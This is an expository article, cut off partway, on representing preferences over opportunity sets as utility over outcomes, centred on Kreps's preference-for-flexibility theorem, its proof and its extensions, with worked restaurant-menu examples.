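# Representing preferences over opportunity sets as utility over outcomes

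## Choosing a set now and an item from it later

A preference over opportunity sets is an agent's ranking of sets of options, where the agent will later pick one option from the set it gets. Economists and philosophers use such rankings to study flexibility and freedom of choice. The main question is whether the ranking follows from how much the agent values the options in each set. Often it does, because the larger set contains a better option than any in the smaller one. But people also seem to want larger sets when the extra options are no better than those they already had, and then something other than the value of the options must explain the preference.

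The usual example is a person who picks a restaurant first and a meal afterwards. The economist David Kreps (1979) used it in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* to illustrate the question of how an agent should rank sets when it will later choose a single object from one of them. Suppose one restaurant serves only steak, another only chicken, and a third both. In the morning the diner books a table, which fixes the menu, a non-empty set of items from which the diner will choose one. (The literature also calls this an "opportunity set" or "option set".) The diner orders in the evening, and the outcome, for now, is just the meal ordered.

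A ranking of sets can express other things than two-stage choice. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field, start from somebody who likes one object better than another and find six rankings of the two single-object sets and the pair, each of them sensible under some reading. With steak as the better dish, they come out like this (≻ means "strictly better than" and ∼ means "exactly as good as"):

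| Ranking | A situation in which it makes sense |
|---|---|
| {steak} ≻ {steak, chicken} ≻ {chicken} | The kitchen picks the dish at random |
| {steak} ≻ {steak, chicken} ∼ {chicken} | The kitchen picks, and the diner looks only at the worst case |
| {steak} ∼ {steak, chicken} ≻ {chicken} | The diner picks, and cares only about the meal |
| {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken} | The diner picks, and may have a change of taste or may value the choice itself |
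| {steak} ≻ {chicken} ≻ {steak, chicken} | Both dishes arrive, and the diner wants neither |
| {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} ∼ {chicken} | The diner picks, and the ranking measures only freedom of choice |

From here on the diner picks, and eats exactly one dish.

### What it means to represent a ranking

Let X be a finite set of n items. Its nonempty subsets are called menus, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them, so ten dishes give 1,023 menus. The agent's menu preference is a ranking ≽, where A ≽ B means that the agent finds menu A at least as good as menu B. The preference is complete if A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any two menus A and B, and transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that both hold.

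A function V that assigns a number to each menu represents the ranking if V(A) ≥ V(B) exactly when A ≽ B. On a finite set, every complete and transitive ranking has such a function. One such function sets V(A) to the number of menus that A is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every menu that B is at least as good as, so V(A) ≥ V(B). If B ≻ A, then B's count includes every menu in A's count and also B itself, which A's count excludes, so V(B) > V(A).

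Only the order of these numbers matters, so values of 9, 7 and 6 for three menus represent the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1. A representation is a claim that the agent ranks menus as if it were comparing these numbers. The agent need not actually compute them, since quite different mental processes could produce the same ranking.

So V is easy to obtain, and its existence doesn't explain why the agent ranks menus as it does. Theorists want to know whether V can have a particular form, built from a utility function u that assigns numbers to *items*. If it can, then with ten dishes, ten numbers determine the ranking of all 1,023 menus, and it is fair to say that the agent values menus for the sake of what is on them.

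### The menu that is worth its best item

In the standard model the value of a menu is the utility of the best thing on it:

V(A) = max { u(x) : x ∈ A }.

Economists call the result the indirect utility ranking because a menu's utility comes only from the item the agent will choose from it. The underlying idea, as Barberà and colleagues put it, is that only the quality of the final choice matters, and anything else about a menu matters at most as a means to a good final choice. The formula also assumes that the agent knows, when choosing a menu, what it will want later, and that it will then choose its favourite item.

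Which menu preferences have this form? Kreps found that one condition is enough. For all menus A and B,

if A ≽ B, then A ∼ A ∪ B.

The condition is that if A is at least as good as B, then adding all of B's items to A makes A neither better nor worse. Kreps calls it "revealed preference", while Barberà and colleagues call it "extension robustness". A complete and transitive ranking of the menus from a finite set is the indirect utility ranking for some u if and only if it meets this condition.

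One direction is immediate. If each menu is worth as much as its best item and A ≽ B, then no item in B is better than the best item in A. The best item in A is therefore also a best item in A ∪ B, so A and A ∪ B have the same value.

For the other direction, start with the one-item menus. A diner with a one-item menu has no choice left to make, so ranking {steak} against {chicken} comes to ranking steak against chicken. Define u as any function that represents the ranking of items obtained in this way. Now take a menu A and label its items so that

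{a₁} ≽ {a₂} ≽ … ≽ {aₚ}.

We can prove that {a₁} ∼ A by adding the items one at a time, following a chain set out by García-Sanz and Alcantud (2021) in *An Advised Indirect-Utility Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. Suppose that {a₁} ∼ {a₁, …, aₖ}, which is trivially true for k = 1. Since {a₁} ≽ {aₖ₊₁}, transitivity gives {a₁, …, aₖ} ≽ {aₖ₊₁}. The condition then gives {a₁, …, aₖ} ∼ {a₁, …, aₖ₊₁}, and by transitivity again {a₁} ∼ {a₁, …, aₖ₊₁}. After p − 1 steps the menu is complete and {a₁} ∼ A. Every menu is therefore as good as its best item on its own, so we can compare two menus by comparing the utilities of their best items.

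The proof derives the agent's utility for items from the menu preference, so that utility need not be known in advance. If an item ranking comes from another source, such as watching what the agent orders, the result does not settle whether it agrees with the derived one. The condition must also hold for all menus, not just single items. For example, a diner might value every one-dish and two-dish menu exactly as much as its best dish, but strictly prefer the menu with all three dishes to any other. Comparing single dishes would not reveal the violation, because the condition fails only where A ∪ B contains all three dishes, as when the worst dish is added to a menu of the other two.

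A weaker condition requires only that every menu be exactly as good as *some* one-item menu drawn from it, not necessarily the best one. García-Sanz and Alcantud show that this allows more rankings, such as one in which {a} is strictly better than {b} but {a, b} is no better than {b}. They prove that the complete and transitive rankings that meet this condition are exactly those of an agent who first narrows each menu to a shortlist and then values the menu by the best item on the shortlist. The shortlist might come from a human adviser, a budget limit, or a search engine whose user never looks past the first page. The agent still values menus using a utility over items, but may not benefit from every item on the menu.

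### When two options together beat either one alone

Now take a diner with this ranking:

{steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} and {steak, chicken} ≻ {chicken}.

In the standard model, no utility function over the two meals can make the two-dish menu strictly better than both {steak} and {chicken}. If u(steak) is at least u(chicken), the two-dish menu is worth exactly as much as {steak}. Otherwise, it is worth exactly as much as {chicken}. The shortlist model cannot produce this preference either, because it makes every menu exactly as good as some one-dish menu drawn from that menu.

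A complete and transitive ranking can break Kreps's condition in only two ways. Suppose that A ≽ B but A and A ∪ B are not equally good. If A ∪ B is worse than A, extra options do harm, as they might for someone on a diet who would rather not see the dessert list. If A ∪ B is better than A, then it is also better than B, which is the steak-and-chicken pattern for menus of any size. An agent who never minds extra options can break the condition only in the second way, so such an agent values each menu at its best item if and only if the ranking never shows this pattern.

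In Ahn and Sarver's retelling of the restaurant story, the agent prefers the restaurant that serves both salad and steak because she is unsure which she will want. Economists had noticed this kind of behaviour well before Kreps. Tjalling Koopmans drafted "On Flexibility of Future Preferences" by 1962 and published it in 1964. At a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences on development planning, he talked about a decision maker who gives up some immediate satisfaction to keep more options open later. He was thinking of a country's capital stock. A planner might build equipment that suits many kinds of production, even though more specialised equipment would be cheaper if the planner knew what the country would produce. Koopmans admitted that his own speculations had not got very far and that the idea was hard to formalise. In his paper for the same meeting, in *Study week on the econometric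 approach to development planning*, he left open whether the idea could be made workable.

Another source was work on why people hold money when other assets pay more. Cash is a large menu, since its owner can turn it into almost anything next month, while a bond that its owner cannot sell early is a small one. Goldman built a model of portfolio choice in which people do not yet know what they will prefer, and *On Random Preferences, Future Flexibility and the Demand for Illiquid Assets* extends it by adding a second alternative to money. In the extended model, people always hold some of the asset with the highest yield to maturity, which is also the least flexible, but they hold it alongside money. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, connected the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive before acting, and applied the idea to liquid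 assets and to delaying irreversible investment.

### Bringing the ranking back to outcomes

There are three main ways to try to defend the claim that the diner cares about meals. To compare them, suppose the diner values the menu {steak, chicken} at 9, {steak} at 7 and {chicken} at 6.

The most obvious way to explain a preference for larger menus is to allow several possible future utility functions. The diner will be in one of two equally likely moods tonight. In one mood steak is worth 10 and chicken 4, and in the other steak is worth 4 and chicken 8. The steak restaurant is then worth 7 on average and the chicken restaurant 6. At the restaurant that serves both, the diner gets 10 or 8 depending on the mood, which averages 9. The diner therefore prefers the restaurant that serves both, even though only meals have utility. Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility identifies the menu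 preferences that can be explained in this general way. Kreps claims only that the agent behaves *as if* it were uncertain about its future tastes.

Uncertainty about the world, like uncertainty about taste, can make a larger menu more valuable. In *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025), the agent picks a menu of acts whose payoffs depend on an unknown state, can then acquire information at a cost, and finally picks an act. The menu is worth the highest expected payoff the agent can get, net of the cost of information. Suppose one bet pays 1 if it rains and another pays 1 if it stays dry, and the two are equally likely. Each bet alone is worth 0.5. If the agent has both on its menu and can learn the weather for 0.1 before choosing, the menu is worth 0.9.

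A different approach gives options a value of their own. If steak is certain to be worth 7 and chicken 6, and having a choice is worth a further 2, the menu values are again 9, 7 and 6. Philosophers have offered several reasons for the extra 2. Barberà and colleagues trace one of them to John Stuart Mill, who thought that choosing between alternatives develops a person's faculties. This makes choice useful even when it doesn't lead to a better meal. Others hold that being free to choose is valuable in itself.

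One can also describe outcomes more finely, so that they include the menu. "Steak, with chicken also on offer" is then a different outcome from "steak, with nothing else on offer", and the diner values the first at 9 and the second at 7. One reason to do this is that, as Barberà and colleagues point out, economic models often describe the alternatives so narrowly that the utility of consuming one of them misses part of what the agent cares about. But if no two menus share an outcome, any complete and transitive ranking of menus fits the standard formula, because each outcome can be given the value of its menu. Someone who describes outcomes this way therefore needs a principle for deciding which differences between them are real.

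All three accounts give 9, 7 and 6, so the ranking of these menus cannot show which account is right, but what the diner later orders might help. Ahn and Sarver note that the literature has almost entirely studied how agents rank menus and left the later choice implicit, although that choice carries information about how uncertain the agent's tastes are. A diner with two moods will order chicken about half the time, while one who simply likes having a choice will book the restaurant with both dishes and order the steak every night.

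## Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility

Two moods were enough to explain why a diner might prefer a restaurant that serves both steak and chicken to a restaurant that serves only one of them. Some rankings of menus need more moods, and others can't be explained this way with any number of moods. Kreps showed that when the set of items is finite, a complete and transitive ranking of menus can be explained by possible future tastes exactly when it satisfies two axioms. (Infinite sets need further conditions.) Both axioms concern only the ranking of menus, so anyone who knows the ranking can check them without knowing the diner's possible moods.

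### The two axioms

Preference for flexibility, which economists also call monotonicity, is the axiom that every menu is at least as good as each of its subsets:

if B ⊆ A, then A ≽ B.

Under this axiom, adding a dish to a menu never makes the menu worse. People sometimes violate it. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini give three reasons why an agent might prefer a smaller menu: it may want to commit itself for strategic reasons, suffer from temptation, or find a long menu hard to think through. They don't assume the axiom for most of their paper, but Kreps's theorem requires it.

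The other axiom now goes by the name of ordinal submodularity. For all menus A, B and C,

if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C.

Kreps assumes that if adding B to a menu makes it no better, then adding B to a larger menu that includes everything on the first makes that menu no better either. Suppose a restaurant serves only steak, and the diner wouldn't care if it started serving tofu as well. Then a restaurant that serves steak and chicken also gains nothing from adding tofu. This is because the diner is never in a mood to order tofu when steak is available, and putting chicken on the menu doesn't create such a mood.

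The name comes from submodular functions, which have diminishing returns, meaning that the value B adds to a menu never grows as the menu gets longer. A ranking doesn't measure the size of gains, so the ordinal axiom covers only the case where B adds nothing.

Extension robustness, the condition that makes every menu worth its best item, implies both axioms, but they don't imply it. The diner who strictly prefers {steak, chicken} to {steak}, and {steak} to {chicken}, satisfies both axioms but violates extension robustness. Ordinal submodularity can't fail when there are only two items, because once A and B are different one-item menus, there is nothing left to add.

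### The theorem

Let X be a finite set of items. Kreps's Theorem 1 is that a complete and transitive ranking of the menus from X satisfies preference for flexibility and ordinal submodularity if and only if there are a finite set S and a function U such that

V(A) = Σₛ max { U(x, s) : x ∈ A }

represents the ranking, where the sum runs over all s in S.

Each subjective state s is a possible future ranking of the items, and U(x, s) is the utility of item x in that state. The formula describes an agent who will learn the state after choosing the menu and before choosing the item. In each state the agent takes the best item on the menu, and the menu's value is the sum of the utilities of these best items over all states. With a single state, the formula reduces to the standard model.

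There is also an ordinal version, Theorem 1′, in which the sum gives way to a more general aggregator F:

V(A) = F(best utility from A in state 1, …, best utility from A in state k).

F can be any strictly increasing function, so V rises whenever the best attainable utility rises in at least one state and falls in none.

The representation restricts how menus are ranked only because F must be strictly increasing. Suppose the diner has one state for each dish, in which that dish is worth 1 and everything else 0. In the steak state, for example, only steak is worth 1. The best utilities attainable from a menu then form a list with a 1 for each dish on the menu and a 0 for each missing dish, so different menus have different lists. If F could be any function, it could assign each list whatever number we like, and the representation would fit every complete and transitive ranking, including that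 of a dieter who hates long menus.

Now suppose F must be weakly increasing, so that doing better in some state never lowers the value of a menu. One checklist is at least as high as another in every place exactly when its menu contains the other menu. Any ranking that satisfies preference for flexibility can therefore be represented this way. So far, the model of possible future tastes rules out only rankings in which extra options make a menu worse.

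Once we require strict increase, the checklist states work only for a diner who strictly gains from every additional dish. For anyone else, we need states in which a worthless addition leaves the best attainable utility unchanged. Such states can exist only if the preference satisfies ordinal submodularity, which says that if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every C. To see why, suppose that A ∼ A ∪ B. Adding B can't lower the best attainable utility in any state, and if it raised that utility in even one state, A ∪ B would be strictly better than A. So B contains nothing that beats the best item in A in any state. It therefore contains nothing that beats the best item in A ∪ C either, and A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C.

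| What we require of the aggregator | Complete and transitive rankings that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All of them |
| Weakly increasing | Those that satisfy preference for flexibility |
| Strictly increasing | Those that satisfy preference for flexibility and ordinal submodularity |
| A sum | The same as for strictly increasing |

The last row is surprising because additivity is usually a demanding assumption in utility theory, but here, as Dekel and colleagues point out, it places no restriction on preferences. The theorem represents a ranking, so we can choose both the numbers and the states. Suppose a diner ranks menus only by how many dishes they have, and we assign the values 1, 4 and 9 to menus with one, two and three dishes. No sum over states gives these values, because in a sum the gain from an extra dish never grows as the menu gets longer. But the values 1, 2 and 3 represent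 the same ranking, and we can get them by using the checklist states and adding up the 1s.

### Building the states out of the ranking

The harder half of the proof starts from a ranking that satisfies the axioms and constructs states and utilities that represent it.

Menu A dominates menu B if adding B to A brings no gain, that is, if A ∼ A ∪ B. Suppose A dominates both B and C. Since A ∼ A ∪ B, ordinal submodularity gives A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C. Since also A ∼ A ∪ C, transitivity gives A ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C, so A dominates B ∪ C. Hence A dominates the union of all the menus it dominates. This union, which we write f(A), is the largest menu A dominates. It contains A and everything the agent could add to A without any gain, and A ∼ f(A).

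A menu A is closed if f(A) = A, meaning that adding any further item would improve it. The full menu X is closed because there is nothing left to add. The proof uses two facts about closed menus.

- If a closed menu contains A, it also contains f(A). To see this, let s be the closed menu. Since A ∼ A ∪ f(A), ordinal submodularity lets us add s to both sides, which gives s ∼ s ∪ f(A). So s dominates f(A), and a closed menu already contains everything it dominates.
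- If one closed menu strictly contains another, it is strictly better. Let s be the larger and t the smaller. Preference for flexibility gives s ≽ t. If the two were equally good, then t ∼ t ∪ s, so t would dominate s and would already contain it.

Now make each closed menu s into a state. Choose a negative number w(s), and set U(x, s) = w(s) if x is on s and U(x, s) = 0 if it is not. In state s, then, the agent takes a loss from every item on s and no loss from anything else. A menu avoids the loss if it has at least one item outside s. It suffers the loss if it lies wholly inside s. The sum in Kreps's formula therefore comes to

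V(A) = the total of w(s) over all closed menus s that contain A.

The numbers w(s) must be negative for this to work. If w(s) were positive, the agent would choose an item from s whenever it could, so w(s) would be added to the value of any menu that merely overlaps s.

It remains to choose the weights so that V orders the menus correctly. Sort the menus into classes of equally good ones, and start with the best class. By the second fact above, the full menu is the only closed menu in it. Give the full menu any negative weight, such as −1. Then go down one class at a time. For each closed menu t in the class, add up the weights of the closed menus that strictly contain t. These weights are already set, because those menus are all strictly better than t. Pick one target value for the class that is lower than all of these totals and lower than the value of the class above. The weight of t is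 the target minus its total, which is always negative. Every closed menu in the class now has the target as its value. So does every other menu A in the class, because A and f(A) are contained in exactly the same closed menus.

For the diner who ranks {steak, chicken} first, then {steak}, then {chicken}, all three menus are closed. The two-dish menu gets −1. Only the two-dish menu strictly contains {steak}, so the total for {steak} is −1. With a target of −2, {steak} gets a weight of −1. The total for {chicken} is also −1, and with a target of −3 it gets a weight of −2. This gives the following utilities:

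| State | Steak | Chicken | Best from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken} | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| {steak} | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| {chicken} | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The bottom row gives the values of the three menus, which are in the right order. The labels can be confusing, because the state labeled {steak} is the one in which the diner would rather have chicken. The state for the full menu subtracts 1 from the value of every menu, so we could leave it out without changing the order.

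Probabilities can produce the same ranking. Suppose the diner has a 0.9 chance of wanting steak and a 0.1 chance of wanting chicken, and gets a utility of 1 from the dish she wants and 0 from the other. Then {steak} is worth 0.9, {chicken} is worth 0.1, and the menu with both is worth 1. This is easier to picture than a table of losses but fits the ranking no better. If we drop the idle state from the table, steak is better by 2 in one state and chicken is better by 1 in the other, which is equivalent to a two-thirds chance of wanting steak and a one-third chance of wanting chicken with the same utilities as before. The ranking of the three menus is consistent with either 0.9 or two-thirds, and shows only that the steak mood counts for more than the chicken mood.

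A state that "counts for more" isn't necessarily more likely either, because the formula contains only the product of its probability and utility. For example, a state with probability 0.9 and utility 1 adds as much to the sum as a state with probability 0.5 and utility 1.8.

A third dish shows the machinery doing a little more. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, describe two people facing the same three options. Alice knows her ranking. Bob isn't sure which of two options he will put first, but he will certainly put the remaining one last. Let Bob's options be steak, chicken and tofu, with tofu last, and suppose that he ranks {steak} above {chicken}. Tofu adds nothing to any menu that has another dish on it, and steak and chicken together are as good as everything. Of the seven menus, four are closed:

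| Closed menu | Total weight of the closed menus that strictly contain it | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken, tofu} | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| {steak, tofu} | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| {chicken, tofu} | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| {tofu} | −4 | −1 | −5 |

The menu {steak} isn't in the table, but {steak, tofu} dominates nothing that {steak} does not, so the two have the same value, −2.

If Alice likes steak best, then chicken, then tofu, her closed menus are {tofu}, {chicken, tofu} and the full menu, and each contains the one before. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique prove that the closed sets form a single chain like this if and only if one ranking of the items is enough to generate them, as in the standard model. Bob's closed menus don't form a chain, since neither {steak, tofu} nor {chicken, tofu} contains the other.

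Functions like f are called closure operators. A closure operator never removes anything from a set, gives a larger set (or the same one) when given a larger set, and has the same effect applied twice as applied once. Chambers, Miller and Yenmez show in *Closure and preferences* that these operators are closely linked to Kreps's work, even without his completeness axiom. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, gives a simple, shorter proof of the theorem using conjugate Möbius inversion, a technique that recovers weights on sets from the values of menus.

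### An agent that wants the complete set

Suppose there are three items, a, b and c, and an agent values every menu with one or two items at 1 and the full menu at 2. Ordinal submodularity rules out these preferences. The agent might be a reader who will borrow only one volume of a three-volume novel but wants a library that has all three.

This ranking satisfies preference for flexibility, since no menu is worse than any of its subsets. But it violates ordinal submodularity, because adding b to {a} leaves the value at 1, while adding b to {a, c} raises it from 1 to 2.

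Kreps's construction fails at its first step. The menu {a} dominates {b} and {c} separately but not {b, c}, so there is no largest menu that {a} dominates. In terms of tastes, b is worth adding to {a, c} only if it is better than both a and c in some state. But then b would also be worth adding to {a}, which contradicts {a} dominating {b}.

The idea that the agent is uncertain about her future tastes does not by itself rule out this ranking, and a weaker form of the idea can accommodate it. We could still call her unreasonable, on the grounds that a reader who will borrow one volume shouldn't care about the other two. That may be right, but it relies on the substantive view that only the volume she ends up with should matter to her.

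Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, keep preference for flexibility and relax ordinal submodularity. They show that every utility representation of such a ranking equals the minmax value of an agent whose payoff depends on the item and on a subjective state:

V(A) = minₛ max { U(x, s) : x ∈ A }.

The agent still picks the best item in each state, but values the menu by its worst state. Three states are enough to represent the agent who wants the complete set. In each state, a different one of the three items is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1. A menu that lacks c, for example, is worth only 1 in the state where c is worth 2, so the agent values it at 1, and only the full menu is worth 2 in all three states.

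This works for any finite menu ranking that satisfies preference for flexibility. To see why, suppose there is one state for each menu B, in which every item on B is worth V(B) and every other item is worth as much as the full menu. In that state, a menu A is worth V(B) if B contains A, and otherwise it is worth as much as the full menu, which has the highest value of any menu. The worst state for A is therefore the one for the least valuable menu that contains A. By preference for flexibility, no menu containing A is worth less than A, so A's value in its worst state is V(A).

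The minimum is weakly but not strictly increasing in each state's utility, because raising utility in a state other than the worst one doesn't change it. The minmax form therefore belongs in the second row of the table of aggregators, and it puts no restriction on menu preferences beyond the one we started with. It can also represent the rankings that Kreps's theorem covers. Suppose again that {steak, chicken} is worth 9, {steak} 7 and {chicken} 6. An agent who always expects the worst fits these values if steak is worth 7 and chicken 9 in one state, and steak is worth 9 and chicken 6 in the other. So even when a ranking satisfies both of Kreps's axioms, we cannot tell from it whether the diner weighs her moods against each other or prepares for the worst of them.

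Gorno and Natenzon also show that their pessimist's later choices differ from those in Ergin's (2003) model of costly contemplation, in which an agent can give up some utility to think about its tastes before choosing.

Another option is to keep the sum but let the utility of some states enter with a minus sign. The positive terms represent reasons for flexibility, and the negative terms reasons for commitment. Gorno (2010), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, proves that every ranking of the menus from a finite set has an additive representation of this kind. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show that 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) states are always enough for n items, or 14 for three items.

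Seven states are enough to represent the agent who wants the complete set. The value of a menu is 2, plus 1 for each item on it, minus 1 for each of the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} with at least one member on it. A one-item menu gets 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, a two-item menu gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the full menu gets 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. Each term, apart from its sign, is the best attainable utility in some state. The constant 2 comes from a state in which all three items are worth 2, and the term for the pair {a, b} comes from a state in which a and b are worth 1 and c is worth 0.

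The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is hard to believe. A state with a minus sign is supposed to be one in which the agent will give in to something it would now rather avoid. But this agent never wants to avoid anything, and it never prefers a menu to a larger one. The formula includes temptations only because it could not represent the ranking without them. If we allow states with either sign and set no further limits, every ranking fits, so we learn nothing about the agent from finding that its ranking fits.

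### Which sets of states will do

The proof builds one set of states, but other sets may represent the same ranking. Dekel and colleagues say that Kreps's Theorem 2 characterises the ways to transform the states without changing the ranking, and that these transformations do not seem to have any simple or useful description.

It is easier to tell whether a particular collection of future rankings can represent the preference, at least if the aggregator can be any strictly increasing function. The collection must reproduce the dominance relation, so that A dominates B (A ∼ A ∪ B) exactly when, in every state, the best item in A is at least as good as the best item in B. Suppose it does. If A does at least as well as B in every state, then A ∼ A ∪ B, and A ∪ B ≽ B, so A ≽ B. If A also does strictly better in some state, then B does not dominate A, so A ∪ B ≻ B and therefore A ≻ B. A strictly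 increasing aggregator that represents the preference therefore exists. For the aggregator to be a sum, we must also choose the sizes of the utilities correctly.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique break a more general version of this test into two parts, which for rankings of items come to the following:

1. Take any of the future rankings and any item x. The items that are no better than x in that ranking must form a closed menu.
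2. For any closed menu and any item not on it, some future ranking must put that item above everything on the menu.

The first part of the test rules out any mood in which Bob likes tofu better than steak. In such a mood, the dishes no better than steak would be either {steak} or {steak, chicken}, and neither menu is closed, because adding tofu makes neither one better. The second part requires a mood in which chicken beats both steak and tofu, because {steak, tofu} is closed and doesn't include chicken. It also requires a mood in which steak beats both chicken and tofu. A mood in which he likes steak and chicken equally and tofu less is optional. So a ranking can require some moods and exclude others even when it doesn't settle which set of states is the right one.

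The same analysis gives the smallest number of states. List the closed menus and cross out each one that is the intersection of others. Then find the largest group of remaining menus in which none contains another. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique prove that the size of this group is the minimum number of rankings. For Bob, {tofu} drops out because it is the intersection of {steak, tofu} and {chicken, tofu}. Those two remain, neither contains the other, and so two rankings are enough. Alice needs one. (When they restate Kreps's theorem, they give the minimum as the number of menus left on the list. That can't be right in general. Someone who knows her strict ranking of ten dishes needs one state, but she has ten closed menus, and none of them is an intersection of others.)

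Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique treat this number as a measure of how complex the agent's preferences are, which gives us a way to judge how good an explanation is. With ten dishes, the standard model needs only ten utilities. For a diner who strictly gains from every extra dish, all 1,023 menus are closed, so Kreps's construction uses 1,023 states with ten utilities each, or ten times as many numbers as there are menus to rank. Ten states would be enough if each dish were the best one in a different state, but then the aggregator would have to encode the whole ranking of menus. The theorem guarantees that her ranking can be represented in terms of tastes, but we can hardly say that the tastes explain much, since they take about as much description as the ranking itself.

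### What the agent has to believe

In his abstract, Kreps puts both "rationalizes" and "uncertain about future tastes" in quotation marks. He means the theorem descriptively. If an agent's ranking of menus satisfies the axioms, an observer can describe the agent as if it were uncertain about what it will want. The agent could agree with both axioms, follow the proof, and still insist that it has never been uncertain about its tastes.

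Suppose a diner likes to have a choice but always orders steak. Her ranking of menus satisfies both axioms, so Kreps's representation of it includes a state in which she wants chicken. The representation correctly describes how she ranks menus but wrongly predicts what she will eat, and we can't detect that error from the axioms.

In 1992 Kreps gave the theorem another interpretation, which Dekel and colleagues take up as the main motivation for their own work. In this interpretation, the agent knows that it can't list everything that might matter. For example, a diner may have no idea what could put her off steak by this evening, but still think that something could, and so book a table at the restaurant that serves both dishes. She only needs to consider how much she might end up enjoying each dish. The subjective states describe these possible payoffs, which stand in for the events she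 can't foresee.

If the agent has a full list of the payoffs that might come about, has it failed to foresee anything? Dekel and colleagues say they are agnostic. The representation may be literally true of the agent, who then foresees every possible payoff, or it may be a convenient description of an agent who cannot imagine the situations that could arise. The agent ranks menus the same way in both cases.

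They also compare their project with that of Leonard Savage, who in 1954 worked out which preferences correspond to having subjective probabilities. In their view, people who find those preferences sensible can use such a result to justify talk of subjective probabilities, while those who think that such talk leaves something out can use it to find the axiom to give up, as Daniel Ellsberg did with one of Savage's. Kreps's axioms can be used in both ways. If someone doubts that all love of flexibility comes from uncertain tastes, the axiom to test, among agents who never mind an extra option, is ordinal submodularity. A violation would prove the point, but the absence of violations would not refute it, as the steak-eater who likes to have a choice shows.

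Using the theorem to give advice is harder. A person who wants help ranking a long list of menus could rank a few of them by feel and check whether her answers fit the axioms. If they don't, she may decide that she made a mistake or, like the reader with the three-volume novel, stand by her answers and reject the axiom they violate. The states that the theorem produces help her less. They summarise the ranking she began with, so they can't give her an independent reason to keep it, and they don't contain separate probabilities that she could compare with the evidence. If she is unsure what she will want, she would do better to work in the opposite direction, by writing down the moods she thinks possible, how likely each one is and how much she would enjoy each dish in it, and then calculating the value of every menu.

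## Infinitely many outcomes, continuity and incomplete preferences

Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility covers only finite sets of items, but a restaurant that will cook a steak of any size between 100 and 400 grams offers infinitely many. His proof relies on finiteness when it joins dominated menus one at a time until it reaches the largest, and again when it chooses weights by working down a finite list of classes. Both steps can fail with infinitely many items.

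### Kreps's theorem for infinite sets

Kreps illustrates one failure with an item ω for which {ω} dominates every other item singly but doesn't dominate all of them together. Such a ranking arises, for example, if the items are ω and the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent values every infinite menu at 1 and every finite menu at 0. This ranking satisfies both of the original axioms. No menu is worse than any of its subsets. If adding B to A brings no gain, then either A is infinite or A and B are both finite, and in both cases adding B to a menu that contains A brings no gain. Adding any one number to {ω} leaves its value at 0, but adding all of them raises it to 1.

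No set of possible future tastes can explain this. If {ω, 5} is no better than {ω}, then 5 is not preferred to ω under any of those tastes. The same is true of every other number, so adding the whole infinite list to {ω} should not improve it.

The other failure concerns the values V assigns. Suppose a diner strictly gains from every extra weight of steak on the menu. For each weight w above 100 grams, compare the menu of all weights below w with the menu that also includes w. The second is strictly better, so V must leave a gap between their values. The gaps for different weights don't overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But there are uncountably many weights and only countably many fractions, so no function V can represent this ranking.

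Kreps's Theorem 4 deals with each failure by adding a condition. Besides preference for flexibility and ordinal submodularity, it requires that

- some function V represents the ranking, and
- every menu dominates the union of all the menus it dominates.

A complete and transitive ranking has an ordinal representation in terms of future tastes if and only if it meets all four conditions. The formula is the same as before, with a strictly increasing aggregator F, except that "best attainable utility" now means the supremum, the smallest number that no item's utility exceeds.

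The states are again the closed menus, those that any further item would improve. In state s, every item on s has utility 0 and every other item has utility 1, so menu A gets 0 exactly when s contains A. Suppose A does at least as well as B in every state. Then every closed menu that contains A also contains B. By the second added condition, there is a largest menu that A dominates. This menu is closed and contains A, so it also contains B, and therefore A dominates B. Because the states reproduce dominance, there is a strictly increasing F, as with finite sets, and it can take its values from V.

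In the finite case, every ranking with an ordinal representation also has an additive one, but Kreps gives an infinite example where this fails. A similar example is the ranking of a diner who cares first about the best steak on the menu and uses chicken only to break ties. There are ordinary steaks of grade 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a perfect steak that beats any collection of ordinary ones. Her ranking can be represented with two states, one for steak and one for chicken, and a strictly increasing aggregator in which the chicken state matters only when the steak state is tied.

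Now suppose that a sum represents it, and that adding chicken to the perfect steak raises the value by δ. In a sum, adding an item to a larger menu never raises the value by more than adding it to a smaller one. Chicken must therefore add at least δ to a steak of any grade. A steak with chicken is still worse than a steak one grade higher, so each grade is worth at least δ more than the one before. The grade 101 steak is then worth at least 100δ more than the grade 1 steak, and the perfect steak is worth more than any finite number.

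### Continuous menus and continuous tastes

The tie-breaking diner's ranking can change abruptly. The diner prefers a menu with only a perfect steak to one with chicken and a slightly worse steak, however small the difference between the steaks. Once the steaks are equally good, the diner prefers the menu with chicken. One might hope to exclude such rankings by requiring that small changes to a menu have only small effects on its place in the ranking.

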